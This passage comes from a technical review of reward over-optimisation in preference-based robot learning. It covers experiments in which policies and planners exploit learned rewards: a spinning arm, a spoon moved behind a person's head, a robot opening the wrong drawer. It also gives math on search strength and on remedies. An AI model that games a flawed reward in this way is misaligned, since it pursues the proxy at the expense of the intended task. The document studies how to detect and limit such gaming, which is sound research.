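| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
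| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy with the worse true return had the higher learned return. Poor optimisation can't explain this, because the optimiser found behaviour that scored higher than the expert's under the learned reward. Overestimation by a critic can't explain it either, because the policies actually earned these returns.

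The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, joint speed correlated slightly with high reward, so the network gave angular velocity a small positive weight. Spinning produced velocities far beyond those in the data, so even this small weight produced a large reward. In the test data, where the folded arm wasn't spinning, the reward model still scored it below a successful reach.

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Almost every training trajectory approached from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The scratching robot made a similar distance error and also turned the end of its arm in circles.

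Too few labels can't be the whole explanation. Test accuracy was close to training accuracy, so there was little overfitting. Tien and colleagues also trained reward models on 780 and 7,140 comparisons. Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised the success rate in feeding from 6% to 60%, but in Reacher only from 4% to 10% and in scratching from 0% to 1%. Reacher's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

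The 52,326 comparisons also carried less information than their number suggests, because they were all the possible pairs of only 324 trajectories. A perfect teacher's answers to all of them amount to a ranking of the 324 trajectories, which carries at most about 2,240 bits. More comparisons of the same trajectories could not have shown that spinning was bad, because none of those trajectories showed an arm spinning.

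Some failures came from the reward model's inputs. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint velocities, greatly improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help in feeding, where the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, does affect the true reward. In another feeding experiment, the reward model couldn't observe the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time. In scratching, performance improved sharply when the reward model received an extra input indicating whether a scratch had happened.

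Results differed on the simulated half-cheetah. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was again higher for a poor policy (1,608) than for the expert (1,101). With 7,140 the two scored about equally, and with 52,326 the expert correctly scored far higher, at 816 against 191 for the poor policy. The policy trained on that last reward still did badly, but this was because the optimiser failed to find much better behaviour that was available under the same learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the half-cheetah's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. A shortage of comparisons may therefore be the main problem on the half-cheetah, which many preference studies use, while manipulation tasks have other problems as well.

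Collecting new labels as the policy trained didn't solve the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien's group sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled all the new pairs and continued training both networks. True performance stayed poor even though test error stayed low. This is a reason not to rely on online labelling alone, although they describe the experiment as preliminary.

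### New policies trained on finished rewards

When the reward model and the policy train together, a good final policy doesn't prove that the final reward is good, because earlier versions of the reward may have guided the policy through stages that the final version scores badly. To test the final reward, one can freeze it and train a new policy on it from scratch.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained new half-cheetah policies on rewards learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for totals of 1 million to 8 million steps, with the number of comparisons fixed. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, 50 in all. Longer training produced better original policies but worse new ones. The paper reports average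 learning curves and sets no threshold for success, so it gives no failure rate for the new policies.

They suggest that the labels explain the reversal. In a training run of 8 million steps, most labelled segments came from a policy that already ran well, and few showed the transition from poor running to good. In a training run of 1 million steps, the segments covered the range of true reward more evenly. A new policy starts out stumbling, and the dataset from the longer run has the fewest labels for that stage.

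This may be a different failure from the spinning arm. A new policy can do badly because it finds behaviour that the learned reward overrates, or because the reward doesn't help it improve while it still moves poorly. Comparing the learned returns of the new and original policies would distinguish these causes, but McKinney and colleagues report only true returns for the cheetah.

Their second environment does show exploitation. An agent in a two-room grid earns reward for staying in the inner room, so its trajectories rarely visit the outer one. With a single reward network, some parts of the outer room got higher learned rewards than anything in the inner room. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney's group averaged five networks, every new policy at least matched its original. In a simpler one-room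 grid, training the original policy for longer did not significantly harm new policies.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports milder results from the same kind of test. On a walker, new policies trained on PEBBLE's frozen rewards usually did slightly worse than the originals. On a four-legged robot, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of labels. A frozen reward can therefore be reusable, but the original policy's return alone doesn't show whether it is.

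### Task success and a specific failure can rise together

Over-optimisation can also do harm while task success is still rising. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using a reward from Robometer, a large model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The experiment is therefore evidence about optimising imperfect rewards in general, rather than about small networks fitted to a few hundred labels.

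The starting policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of trials and only the wrong one in 14.1%. Averaged over five training runs per reward, the changes in percentage points were:

| Training reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on Robometer would have seemed to work if only success had been tracked. A second visual reward model produced the same pattern. The pattern also appeared on a real robot arm, where policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on task completion.

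The cause lies in how Robometer scored the starting policy's own attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which leaves an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose the policy maximises average reward minus a penalty $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each attempt $\tau$ according to its reward:

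$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

If a strong penalty allows the policy to change only a little, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average. Opening either drawer scored well above 0.32, so both outcomes became more common and attempts that achieved nothing became less common. Opening the wrong drawer can become more common even though Robometer ranked it slightly below success.

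The effect of stronger optimisation on true performance depends on which attempts the reward model scores highest. If those are failures involving the wrong drawer, they eventually displace successes and the task success rate falls, as in the familiar over-optimisation curve. Luo and colleagues saw this in both runs of one drawer experiment in which the policy could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random inputs.

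They also used the rule to make predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, they predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often in one arrangement of the cubes but not in two others. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and eliminated them in the others. The rule was right in all nine studies, and Luo's group had made seven of the predictions in advance. Using the rule requires someone to label the starting policy's outcomes, and it can't predict behaviour that the starting policy never shows, such as a Reacher arm that only starts spinning during training.

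### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

Held-out accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training uses the reward model only on the current policy's outputs, so accuracy on other outputs may be misleading. Liu, Shi and Sun likewise argue that the reward model must be reliable in the regions that optimisation leads to, which a test set drawn from the original data may not cover.

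Tien and colleagues measured this difference with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that ignores scale and other differences that don't affect the best policy. They calculated it on the training data and on the behaviour that arose during policy training. In one feeding experiment, on the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the behaviour from policy training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). A larger reward network likewise looked better than a smaller one on the training data but worse on the behaviour its policy produced. Higher validation accuracy didn't always lead to a better policy either. In the experiments with noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

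Accuracy can mislead even when the test uses the policy's own behaviour, because easy pairs hide the hard ones. On the starting policy's attempts in the drawer task, a random success had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random failure. But only 17% of failures were wrong-drawer failures, and against those the chance was 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. Against the other failures it was about 91%. The overall figure is the weighted average:

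$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Training makes hopeless attempts rarer, so the comparisons that decide what the policy does next are increasingly the hard ones.

A low average error has the same weakness. Fluri, Lang and colleagues argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still lead to high *regret*, the gap in true return between the best policy and the one that training produces. Suppose kicking makes up one in 10,000 steps of the data, and the learned reward is too high by 1 on those steps and exact everywhere else. The average error is then 0.0001 on the data, but 1 for a policy that only kicks.

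A small enough average error would rule this out if the data covered every behaviour. If every behaviour makes up at least a share $q$ of the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ limits the error on any one of them to $\varepsilon/q$. With $q$ at one in 10,000, guaranteeing that every error is below 0.05 requires an average error below 0.000005. For behaviour that is missing from the data, $q$ is zero and the average error places no limit on the error.

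*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) formalises the same idea with a bound on regret. The bound depends on the reward's error on the labelled data and on a *coverage factor*, which is large when optimisation leads to behaviour that the data rarely include. If the rewards are bounded, so is the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that no learning method can avoid this in the worst case. For any method, there is some true reward for which regret is at least of the order of

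$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\mathcal{F}|}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $C$ measures how poor the coverage is, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The method chooses from $|\mathcal{F}|$ reward functions, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best one. More examples from the same data shrink only the second term. If none of the functions matches the true reward exactly, the first term remains no matter how many labels there are, and it is a hundred times larger when $C$ is 10,000 than when $C$ is 1.

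## What happens when a planner searches directly against the learned reward?

A policy in training moves away from the labelled behaviour over thousands of updates, but a planner can leave it within a few time steps. The planner searches many simulated futures at every step and may choose any behaviour among them that the reward model overrates. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Soovadeep Bakshi and Apurba Bose measured the effect on true return, using a planner that tested its plans in the same simulator that ran the robot. Its predictions were therefore exact, so a fall in true return could come only from the learned reward or the search.

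### From sampled plans to one action

The study used *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI). Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, breaks it down into three steps, which the controller repeats at every time step:

1. Add random noise to a base plan to get many different action sequences.
2. Simulate each sequence and add up its reward.
3. Average the sequences, with more weight on those with higher totals, and execute the first action of the average.

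Bakshi and Bose sampled 256 plans of 20 steps each, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 for every action. Their base plan came from a *cloned policy*, a network trained to imitate behaviour in the dataset. If plan $i$ has a total learned reward of $\hat J_i$, its weight is proportional to

$$e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the temperature. They standardised the learned reward per step, and called $\lambda = 3$ gentle search and $\lambda = 0.01$ hard search. At 3, a plan that scores 3 points more than another gets 2.7 times its weight. At 0.01, a plan that scores only 0.1 more gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the planner nearly always executes the single top-scoring plan.

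As in policy training with a KL penalty, these weights balance a higher learned return against the KL divergence from a starting point, which here is equal weights on the cloned policy's noisy plans. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, derived MPPI from this kind of trade-off and used it to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track.

At a very high temperature, all 256 plans get equal weight, so the reward has no influence. This *uniform averaging* still does worse than running the cloned policy directly, partly because the planner clips actions to their allowed range. If the cloned policy's action is at the upper limit of 1, noise can only lower it, and the average falls to about 0.8.

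### Tasks, labels and runs

Two of the five main tasks were simulated locomotion, with a half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected the labels for these tasks in *Uni-RLHF* by paying about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips. Bakshi and Bose used 2,000 of these comparisons per task, each between two 200-step segments. The labels agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for the half-cheetah and 64% for the hopper.

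In the other three tasks, a simulated Meta-World arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. The cloned policy learned from 10 scripted demonstrations. The segments to compare came from these demonstrations and from 100 runs of the cloned policy with varying amounts of action noise. A scripted teacher whose errors followed the Bradley–Terry model labelled 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments per task and agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of them.

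The researchers also compared clips themselves, without knowing which had the higher true return. Each labelled 300 drawer pairs, 100 of them in common, and they also labelled 300 plate pairs. When they chose a winner, they agreed with the true ranking about 97% of the time, but they called 13–18% of pairs ties.

For each set of labels, they trained five small reward networks from different random initialisations and tested each from two starting positions, giving ten runs. The most important comparisons use 20 runs. The runs are not fully independent because they share networks and starting positions.

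### Harder search, lower returns

The table shows average true returns, with the number of successful runs for the arm tasks.

| Controller | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 scripted labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 scripted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Uniform averaging | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
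| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

In every column, hard search on the learned reward did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy. On the half-cheetah, the drawer and the plate, hard search on the true reward beat the cloned policy, so the search method works when the reward is right. The hopper result is weaker evidence because harder search lowered the return even with the true reward, from 575 to 396. In most runs the hopper fell over before the end of the episode, and a 20-step plan is too short to prevent this.

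The largest drop came with the human drawer labels. Gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20. The reward model's held-out accuracy was 0.97, the highest in the study. Pooling both researchers' labels, 500 in all, did not help. In recorded episodes, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With the scripted labels, it held its hand in a corner of the workspace that the reward model rated highly but no labelled clip had shown.

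On the plate task, however, hard search scored higher with 300 human labels (1,066) than with scripted labels on the same pairs (499), though its score fell to 681 with 500 human labels. With 2,000 scripted labels, moving from gentle to hard search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but lowered the plate return from 977 to 319.

Searching against the learned reward raised the return on the window task from 295 with uniform averaging to between 375 and 392 with hard search, at every label count tested. It had no clear effect on a button-pressing task.

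The failures persisted when the planner replaced the exact simulator with networks that had learned the dynamics from data. Harder search on the learned reward still lowered the return, from 377 to 255 on the half-cheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer, while harder search on the true reward still raised it. A reward model that saw only camera images was just as vulnerable. Trained on the same 500 drawer labels, it had a held-out accuracy of 0.87, but hard search against it opened the drawer in one run out of ten.

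Some robot systems apply best-of-n sampling to single actions instead of planning several steps ahead. This failed in a similar way when the reward model was trained on few comparisons. On the drawer task, taking a single noisy copy of the cloned policy's action gave a return of 755. Choosing the best of 16 such copies with a model trained on 500 comparisons lowered the return to 530. With 2,000 comparisons, choosing gave a higher return than taking one noisy action for every number of candidates tested.

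### Pairs that people could not tell apart

The human labels were more accurate than the scripted ones, yet on the drawer they produced the worse reward for planning. Bakshi and Bose traced this to the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the labeller had called ties. They retrained the reward model on variants of the same data and repeated the hard search:

| Training data | Runs in which the drawer opened |
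| --- | --- |
| Human labels, including 55 ties | 0 of 20 |
| All pairs in their true order | 6 of 10 |
| The same, without 55 random pairs | 6 of 10 |
| The same, without the 55 tied pairs | None |

Removing the tied pairs made the search fail, even though every remaining label was correct. Removing 55 random pairs did not make it fail, so the number of labels was not the cause. The ties had hidden small differences that the planner needed, because its 256 plans are all variations on one base plan and often differ only slightly.

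This also helps explain the high held-out accuracy. A test on decided pairs leaves out the pairs people find hardest, so a model can score well on it without learning to order close cases.

In earlier experiments with the PEBBLE training loop, ties did not seriously hurt performance. Those experiments trained policies and kept collecting labels on new behaviour, whereas the planner here had a fixed reward. The results may therefore be compatible, but nobody has tested ties under both conditions on the same task.

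### Accuracy on clips and on plans

Bakshi and Bose ran the cloned policy, stopped at states along the way and scored the planner's 256 plans with both the learned and the true reward. The drawer model trained on 500 scripted labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the planner's plans had a correlation of 0.07 with the true returns. If both the scores and the true returns follow bell curves, the model orders only about 52% of random pairs of plans correctly.

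Accuracy and correlation can differ this much because they come from different comparisons. The labelled segments last 50 steps and come from runs whose action noise ranges from none to heavy, so one segment is often clearly better. The plans last only 20 steps and all start from the same state. Luo and colleagues likewise found that a visual reward model had good overall accuracy but could not distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one.

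The mismatch also occurred in the other direction: the learned reward's correlation with the true reward per step was only 0.08 on the labelled hopper data, but 0.66 over the planner's plans. A poor result on labelled data therefore does not prove that a reward is useless for planning.

The correlation over plans, $\rho$, determines what happens when search begins. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. For small $d$, the average true return of the weighted plans changes by approximately

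$$\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_J\,d$$

where $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the plans' true returns. As search gets harder, this average keeps rising for as long as the learned and true returns are positively correlated *under the current weights*. It starts to fall when the reward model no longer orders its own top-scoring plans correctly.

Over whole episodes, the change in true return followed a curve of the form $ad - bd^2$, the same form that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling in language models. The curve explained 79–99% of the variation when fitted to each task separately. The return peaked near $d = 1.2$ for the half-cheetah and near $d = 1.0$ for the hopper, but rose throughout on the window task. Sharing the weight equally among the best 61 of 256 plans gives a $d$ of 1.2, and choosing only the best one gives 2.35.

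With 500 labels, the drawer and plate returns fell from the start. A correlation of 0.07 predicts a tiny gain for the drawer, but it was measured on states that the cloned policy visits, and the planner soon reaches others. In every task where search lowered the return, except the half-cheetah, the reward model ranked plans less accurately on the states that hard search visited.

For the drawer task, the initial slope $a$ rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of scripted labels and crossed zero near 1,200 labels. Below that number, even a little search did harm. This threshold comes from a trend across five label counts on one task, and on the plate task the slope was still negative at 2,000 labels.

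### How large a gain can a search guarantee?

A short argument shows why hard search is risky even with a good reward model. Suppose the planner has $N$ plans with true returns $J_i$ and learned returns $\hat J_i$, so that the errors are $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$. Let $w_i$ be the weight of plan $i$ relative to equal weighting. The $w_i$ average 1, and $w_i = 2$ means that the plan counts double. Compared with equal weighting, the learned and true gains from the search are

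$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\hat J_i, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)J_i$$

The planner can calculate $\hat\Delta$ but not $\Delta$. Bakshi and Bose prove that

$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors over the plans and $s$ measures how far the search has moved from equal weights. ($s^2$ is known as the χ² divergence.)

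For the proof, subtract the two gains:

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,e_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e)$$

Subtracting the average error $\bar e$ changes nothing because the terms $w_i - 1$ sum to zero, so an error that all plans share does no harm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $s\,\sigma_e$, where $s$ is the root mean square of $w_i - 1$ and $\sigma_e$ is the root mean square of $e_i - \bar e$. It equals this bound when each plan's excess error is proportional to its extra weight, so no smaller bound can hold for all errors.

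The search is certain to bring a gain only if $\hat\Delta$ exceeds $\sigma_e s$. Comparisons do not fix the scale of the learned reward, so we must first convert the true returns to the same units. If we do this with a least-squares fit, the spread of the errors is $\sigma_e = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the learned returns.

Suppose the learned returns of 256 plans follow a bell curve and the planner executes the best one. That plan has $w_i = 256$ and the rest have 0, so $s = \sqrt{255} \approx 16$. The best of 256 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.83 standard deviations above the mean. A guaranteed gain then requires

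$$2.83\,\hat\sigma > 16\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

which means a correlation above about 0.98. Spreading the weight over more plans makes the requirement much weaker:

| Plans sharing the weight equally | Distance moved, $s$ | Learned gain, in units of $\hat\sigma$ | Correlation needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best 128 of 256 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Best 16 of 256 | 3.9 | 1.97 | 0.86 |
| Best 1 of 256 | 16.0 | 2.83 | 0.98 |

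Searching more plans also raises the required correlation, because $s$ grows as $\sqrt{N}$ while the best score grows only as about $\sqrt{2\log N}$. With 1,024 plans, the required correlation for the single best plan is 0.995. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a similar result for language models, where the loss from picking the best of $N$ responses can grow as $\sqrt{N}$ times the reward model's error.

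Search can still succeed when the correlation is below 0.98. In the bell-curve case that Gao and colleagues analysed, with errors independent of the true returns, picking the best-scoring plan still helps on average. The guarantee is stricter because it has to cover the worst case, in which almost all the error falls on the chosen plan.

In measurements at 2,042 states, hard search had a higher average gain in 10 of 13 settings than a rule designed for the worst case. But at its worst state in each setting, it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true plan return. An episode has 150 or 200 steps, so the planner has many chances to reach such a state.

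### A temperature that allows for the error

The worst-case rule maximises the guaranteed gain, $\hat\Delta - \sigma s$, for an assumed error spread $\sigma$. At the maximum, shifting a little weight between any two plans in use must leave the guarantee unchanged. This means that $\hat J_i - \sigma(w_i-1)/s$ has the same value for every plan with positive weight, so the weight rises in a straight line with the learned return:

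$$w_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat J_i - c}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad \lambda s = \sigma$$

The constant $c$ makes the weights average 1. Plans that score below $c$ get no weight. These *χ² weights* rise less steeply than exponential ones, so a single very high score has less influence. Wang, So and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*, had already introduced a family of planners that includes this rule, ordinary MPPI and the cross-entropy method as special cases. Bakshi and Bose added the condition $\lambda s = \sigma$, which sets the temperature.

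The condition gives a rule for when to stop lowering the temperature. At high temperatures every plan has positive weight, and $\lambda s$ equals $\hat\sigma$, the spread of the learned returns. As the temperature falls, more plans drop to zero weight and $\lambda s$ shrinks. The temperature should fall no further once $\lambda s$ reaches the error spread. If the error spread is at least $\hat\sigma$, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the rule gives every plan equal weight. This happens when the correlation $\rho$ is zero or negative. Any positive correlation allows some guaranteed gain, though it may be very small.

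For a linear reward, they also combine the bound with the estimation result of Zhu and colleagues to show how many labels are needed to guarantee a gain. This number grows in proportion to the ratio of the plans' variance to the labelled pairs' variance in the least-covered direction. Noisier plans therefore need more labels as well as more computation.

### Calibration on 100 ranked pairs

A robot can't calculate the error spread because it doesn't know the true returns. Disagreement within an ensemble is an obvious substitute, but it underestimated the spread by a factor of up to 2.8, since models trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead estimate the correlation from a small test on the planner's own plans:

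1. Before deployment, someone ranks 100 pairs of plans that the planner has sampled.
2. The share of pairs that the reward model orders the same way, $c_{100}$, gives an estimated correlation of $\hat\rho = \sin\big(\pi(c_{100} - \tfrac12)\big)$, which assumes that returns follow bell curves. Agreement on 50 pairs gives 0, and agreement on 75 gives 0.71.
3. At every time step, the planner sets $\sigma = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ and finds the temperature at which $\lambda s = \sigma$. If $\hat\rho$ is zero or negative, it uses equal weights.

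A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate. When the true agreement is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, or about 0.16 in $\hat\rho$. The correlation also varies between states, so a single estimate for the whole task can't guarantee safety in all of them.

The next table compares this rule with other remedies, all using learned rewards. A *cautious ensemble* uses the average of the five models' predictions minus one standard deviation. The rows from "χ² weights" through "χ² weights with the ensemble average" use a low temperature of 0.01. The automatic method adjusts the temperature without ranked pairs.

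| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 scripted | Drawer, 300 human | Plate, 500 scripted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| χ² weights, ensemble average | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
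| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |

The calibrated rule limits the damage from a bad reward more than it improves the robot's behaviour. It was the only method that succeeded in every run on the arm, but it did worse there than the cloned policy without a planner. With the human drawer labels, it avoided failure by turning the search off, so its return of 852 matches that of uniform averaging. It beat the cloned policy only on the hopper, and on the window task it was too cautious to get all of the available gain.

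The rule also relied on ideal rankings, because the 100 pairs in this table were ranked by true return. When one researcher ranked the pairs instead, and the planner used the reward model trained on their labels, the rule allowed too much search and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the rule allowed almost no search and the drawer opened in all 10.

Ties were again part of the problem, because both people called about 70% of the pairs ties and the remaining pairs were probably the easy ones, which made agreement look too high. Correcting for the share of ties restored the first person's result to 10 out of 10. The correction can't remove a bias that the person shares with the reward model. Such a bias can make the rule search too hard, while random ranking mistakes only make it more cautious. The rankings should therefore come from someone who didn't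 supply the training labels.

### Why different remedies work on different tasks

The cautious ensemble raised the drawer return with scripted labels from 504 to 801 but did not help on the plate. Bakshi and Bose base their explanation on the learned return of the episodes the robot actually carried out. On the drawer with scripted labels, harder search raised this learned return while the true return fell, which is over-optimisation in the usual sense. The arm had reached states that the models overrated by different amounts, so subtracting their disagreement helped.

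On the plate task, and with human labels, harder search lowered the learned return of the executed episodes as well. The planner chose plans that scored well, but it did not achieve those scores after replanning at later steps. The models agreed about these plans, so a penalty on disagreement had little effect and only gentler search helped. This explanation fits the table, but no experiment has tested it directly.

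Adding up the effects of each choice over an episode supports part of it. On the drawer task, selecting plans by learned reward changed the total true return by −151 with 500 scripted labels and −373 with human labels, compared with +632 when selecting by the true reward. On the plate task the total was positive, so the chosen plans were better over their 20 steps and the loss came later. The guarantee behind the calibrated rule covers only those 20 steps, so it can't prevent later losses.

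χ² weights didn't reliably help at a fixed low temperature. At the same distance from equal weights, they gave about the same true return as exponential weights, so their benefit comes mainly from moving less. More aggressive optimisers did worse on the arm. A cross-entropy planner inspired by *UBP2* (2026), which repeatedly resamples around its best plans and favours those with uncertain rewards, scored 68 on the plate task with no successes. It collapsed even without the preference for uncertainty.

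### Labels on the planner's own behaviour

The largest improvement came from changing which clips were labelled. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer reward on 250 comparisons from the original data, ran the planner on that reward, and drew the other 250 comparisons from the resulting episodes. Hard search then reached a return of 834 and opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 504 and 11 of 20 when all 500 comparisons came from the original data. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, with 10 successes in 10 runs. This is above the cloned policy's 898 and about the same as the result with 2,000 labels from the original data.

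*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for this idea. In each round, the method picks a new starting state and runs both the current learned planner and a randomly chosen earlier controller from it. A person then compares the two results. On a simulated system of oscillating masses, the method matched the stated preferences with fewer comparisons than random sampling.

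Labelling the planner's own behaviour can correct a specific error, such as a high reward for an empty corner of the workspace, because the labelled behaviour shows the arm there. Tien and colleagues found no such benefit when they repeatedly labelled a policy's latest behaviour, so the benefit may depend on the task or on how the controller uses the reward. The drawer experiment tested only one round of new labels on one simulated task, and a harder search could still find errors that this round did not reveal.

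## Which changes to reward training reduce overfitting?

Labelling more comparisons takes people's time, so most proposed remedies keep the same labels and change how the reward model learns from them. Some limit the margin, which is the difference between the predicted rewards of the two options being compared. Others train the network on the robot's dynamics, generate extra training data without further human labelling, or replace the usual network with a different kind of model.

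Most of the studies judge a remedy by the policy's true return or success rate. They seldom report accuracy on held-out comparisons, and none of the four main studies plots learned return against true return as the policy trains. A higher true return or success rate may mean that the reward model overfits less, but it can also come from a more accurate critic or a reward that is easier to learn from.

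### Capping the margin

Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and a label of 0 with $\varepsilon$, and leaves ties at ½. Bai and colleagues use it in STAR with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If the labeller preferred clip A, the loss becomes

$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its slope with respect to the margin is $\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero when the predicted probability equals $1-\varepsilon$. The loss therefore has its minimum at a finite margin:

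$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this margin is $\log 19 = 2.94$, which corresponds to a 95% confident prediction. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives 4.60, and 0.1 gives 2.20. Iterative data smoothing gradually moves labels towards the model's own predictions, whereas STAR moves every decided label by the same fixed amount.

The cap is soft, so a pair's margin can stay above 2.94 if other comparisons keep it there. At a margin of 0, the slope of the loss is −0.45, which pushes the two clips' rewards apart. At a margin of 10, the slope is 0.05, which pulls them back toward each other only one-ninth as strongly.

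Label smoothing has exactly the same average effect on the loss as reversing 5% of the labels at random. It compresses rewards in the same way, because narrow and overwhelming wins have the same target margin of 2.94.

How much this cap narrows the overall range depends on which clips the labeller compares. Suppose the labeller prefers A to B and B to C. With only these two comparisons, each gap settles at 2.94, so the gap between A and C is 5.89. If the labeller also prefers A to C, that pair has a target of 2.94 too, and the loss is lowest when the two smaller gaps are 2.31 and the large one is 4.62. The ordinary loss would keep widening all three. Comparing very good clips with very bad ones therefore narrows the range further. Bai and colleagues normalised their plots, so we can't tell from them how much the range narrowed in practice.

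### A critic that trusts only what the robot has tried

STAR also changes how the policy trains. It builds on PEBBLE but uses TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that has no entropy bonus and takes the lower of two critics' estimates. To these it adds a *conservative critic*, which learns only from state–action pairs in stored experience. An ordinary critic's training target depends on the value of whatever action the policy would take next, even one the robot has never tried. The conservative critic instead uses a soft maximum over stored actions:

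$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(Q/\beta)\big]$$

This lies between the average value, when $\beta$ is large, and the highest value, when $\beta$ is small. (The paper prints $1/\beta$ outside the exponential, but the limits it gives hold only with $1/\beta$ inside.)

The conservative critic's values $Q$ define a reference policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 applies to the actor's KL divergence from this reference policy. The reference policy has a fixed temperature of 1, so if the rewards shrank to a tenth of their size, the policy would become much more random and steer the actor less. The margin cap and the penalty may therefore need tuning together, which the experiments did not examine.

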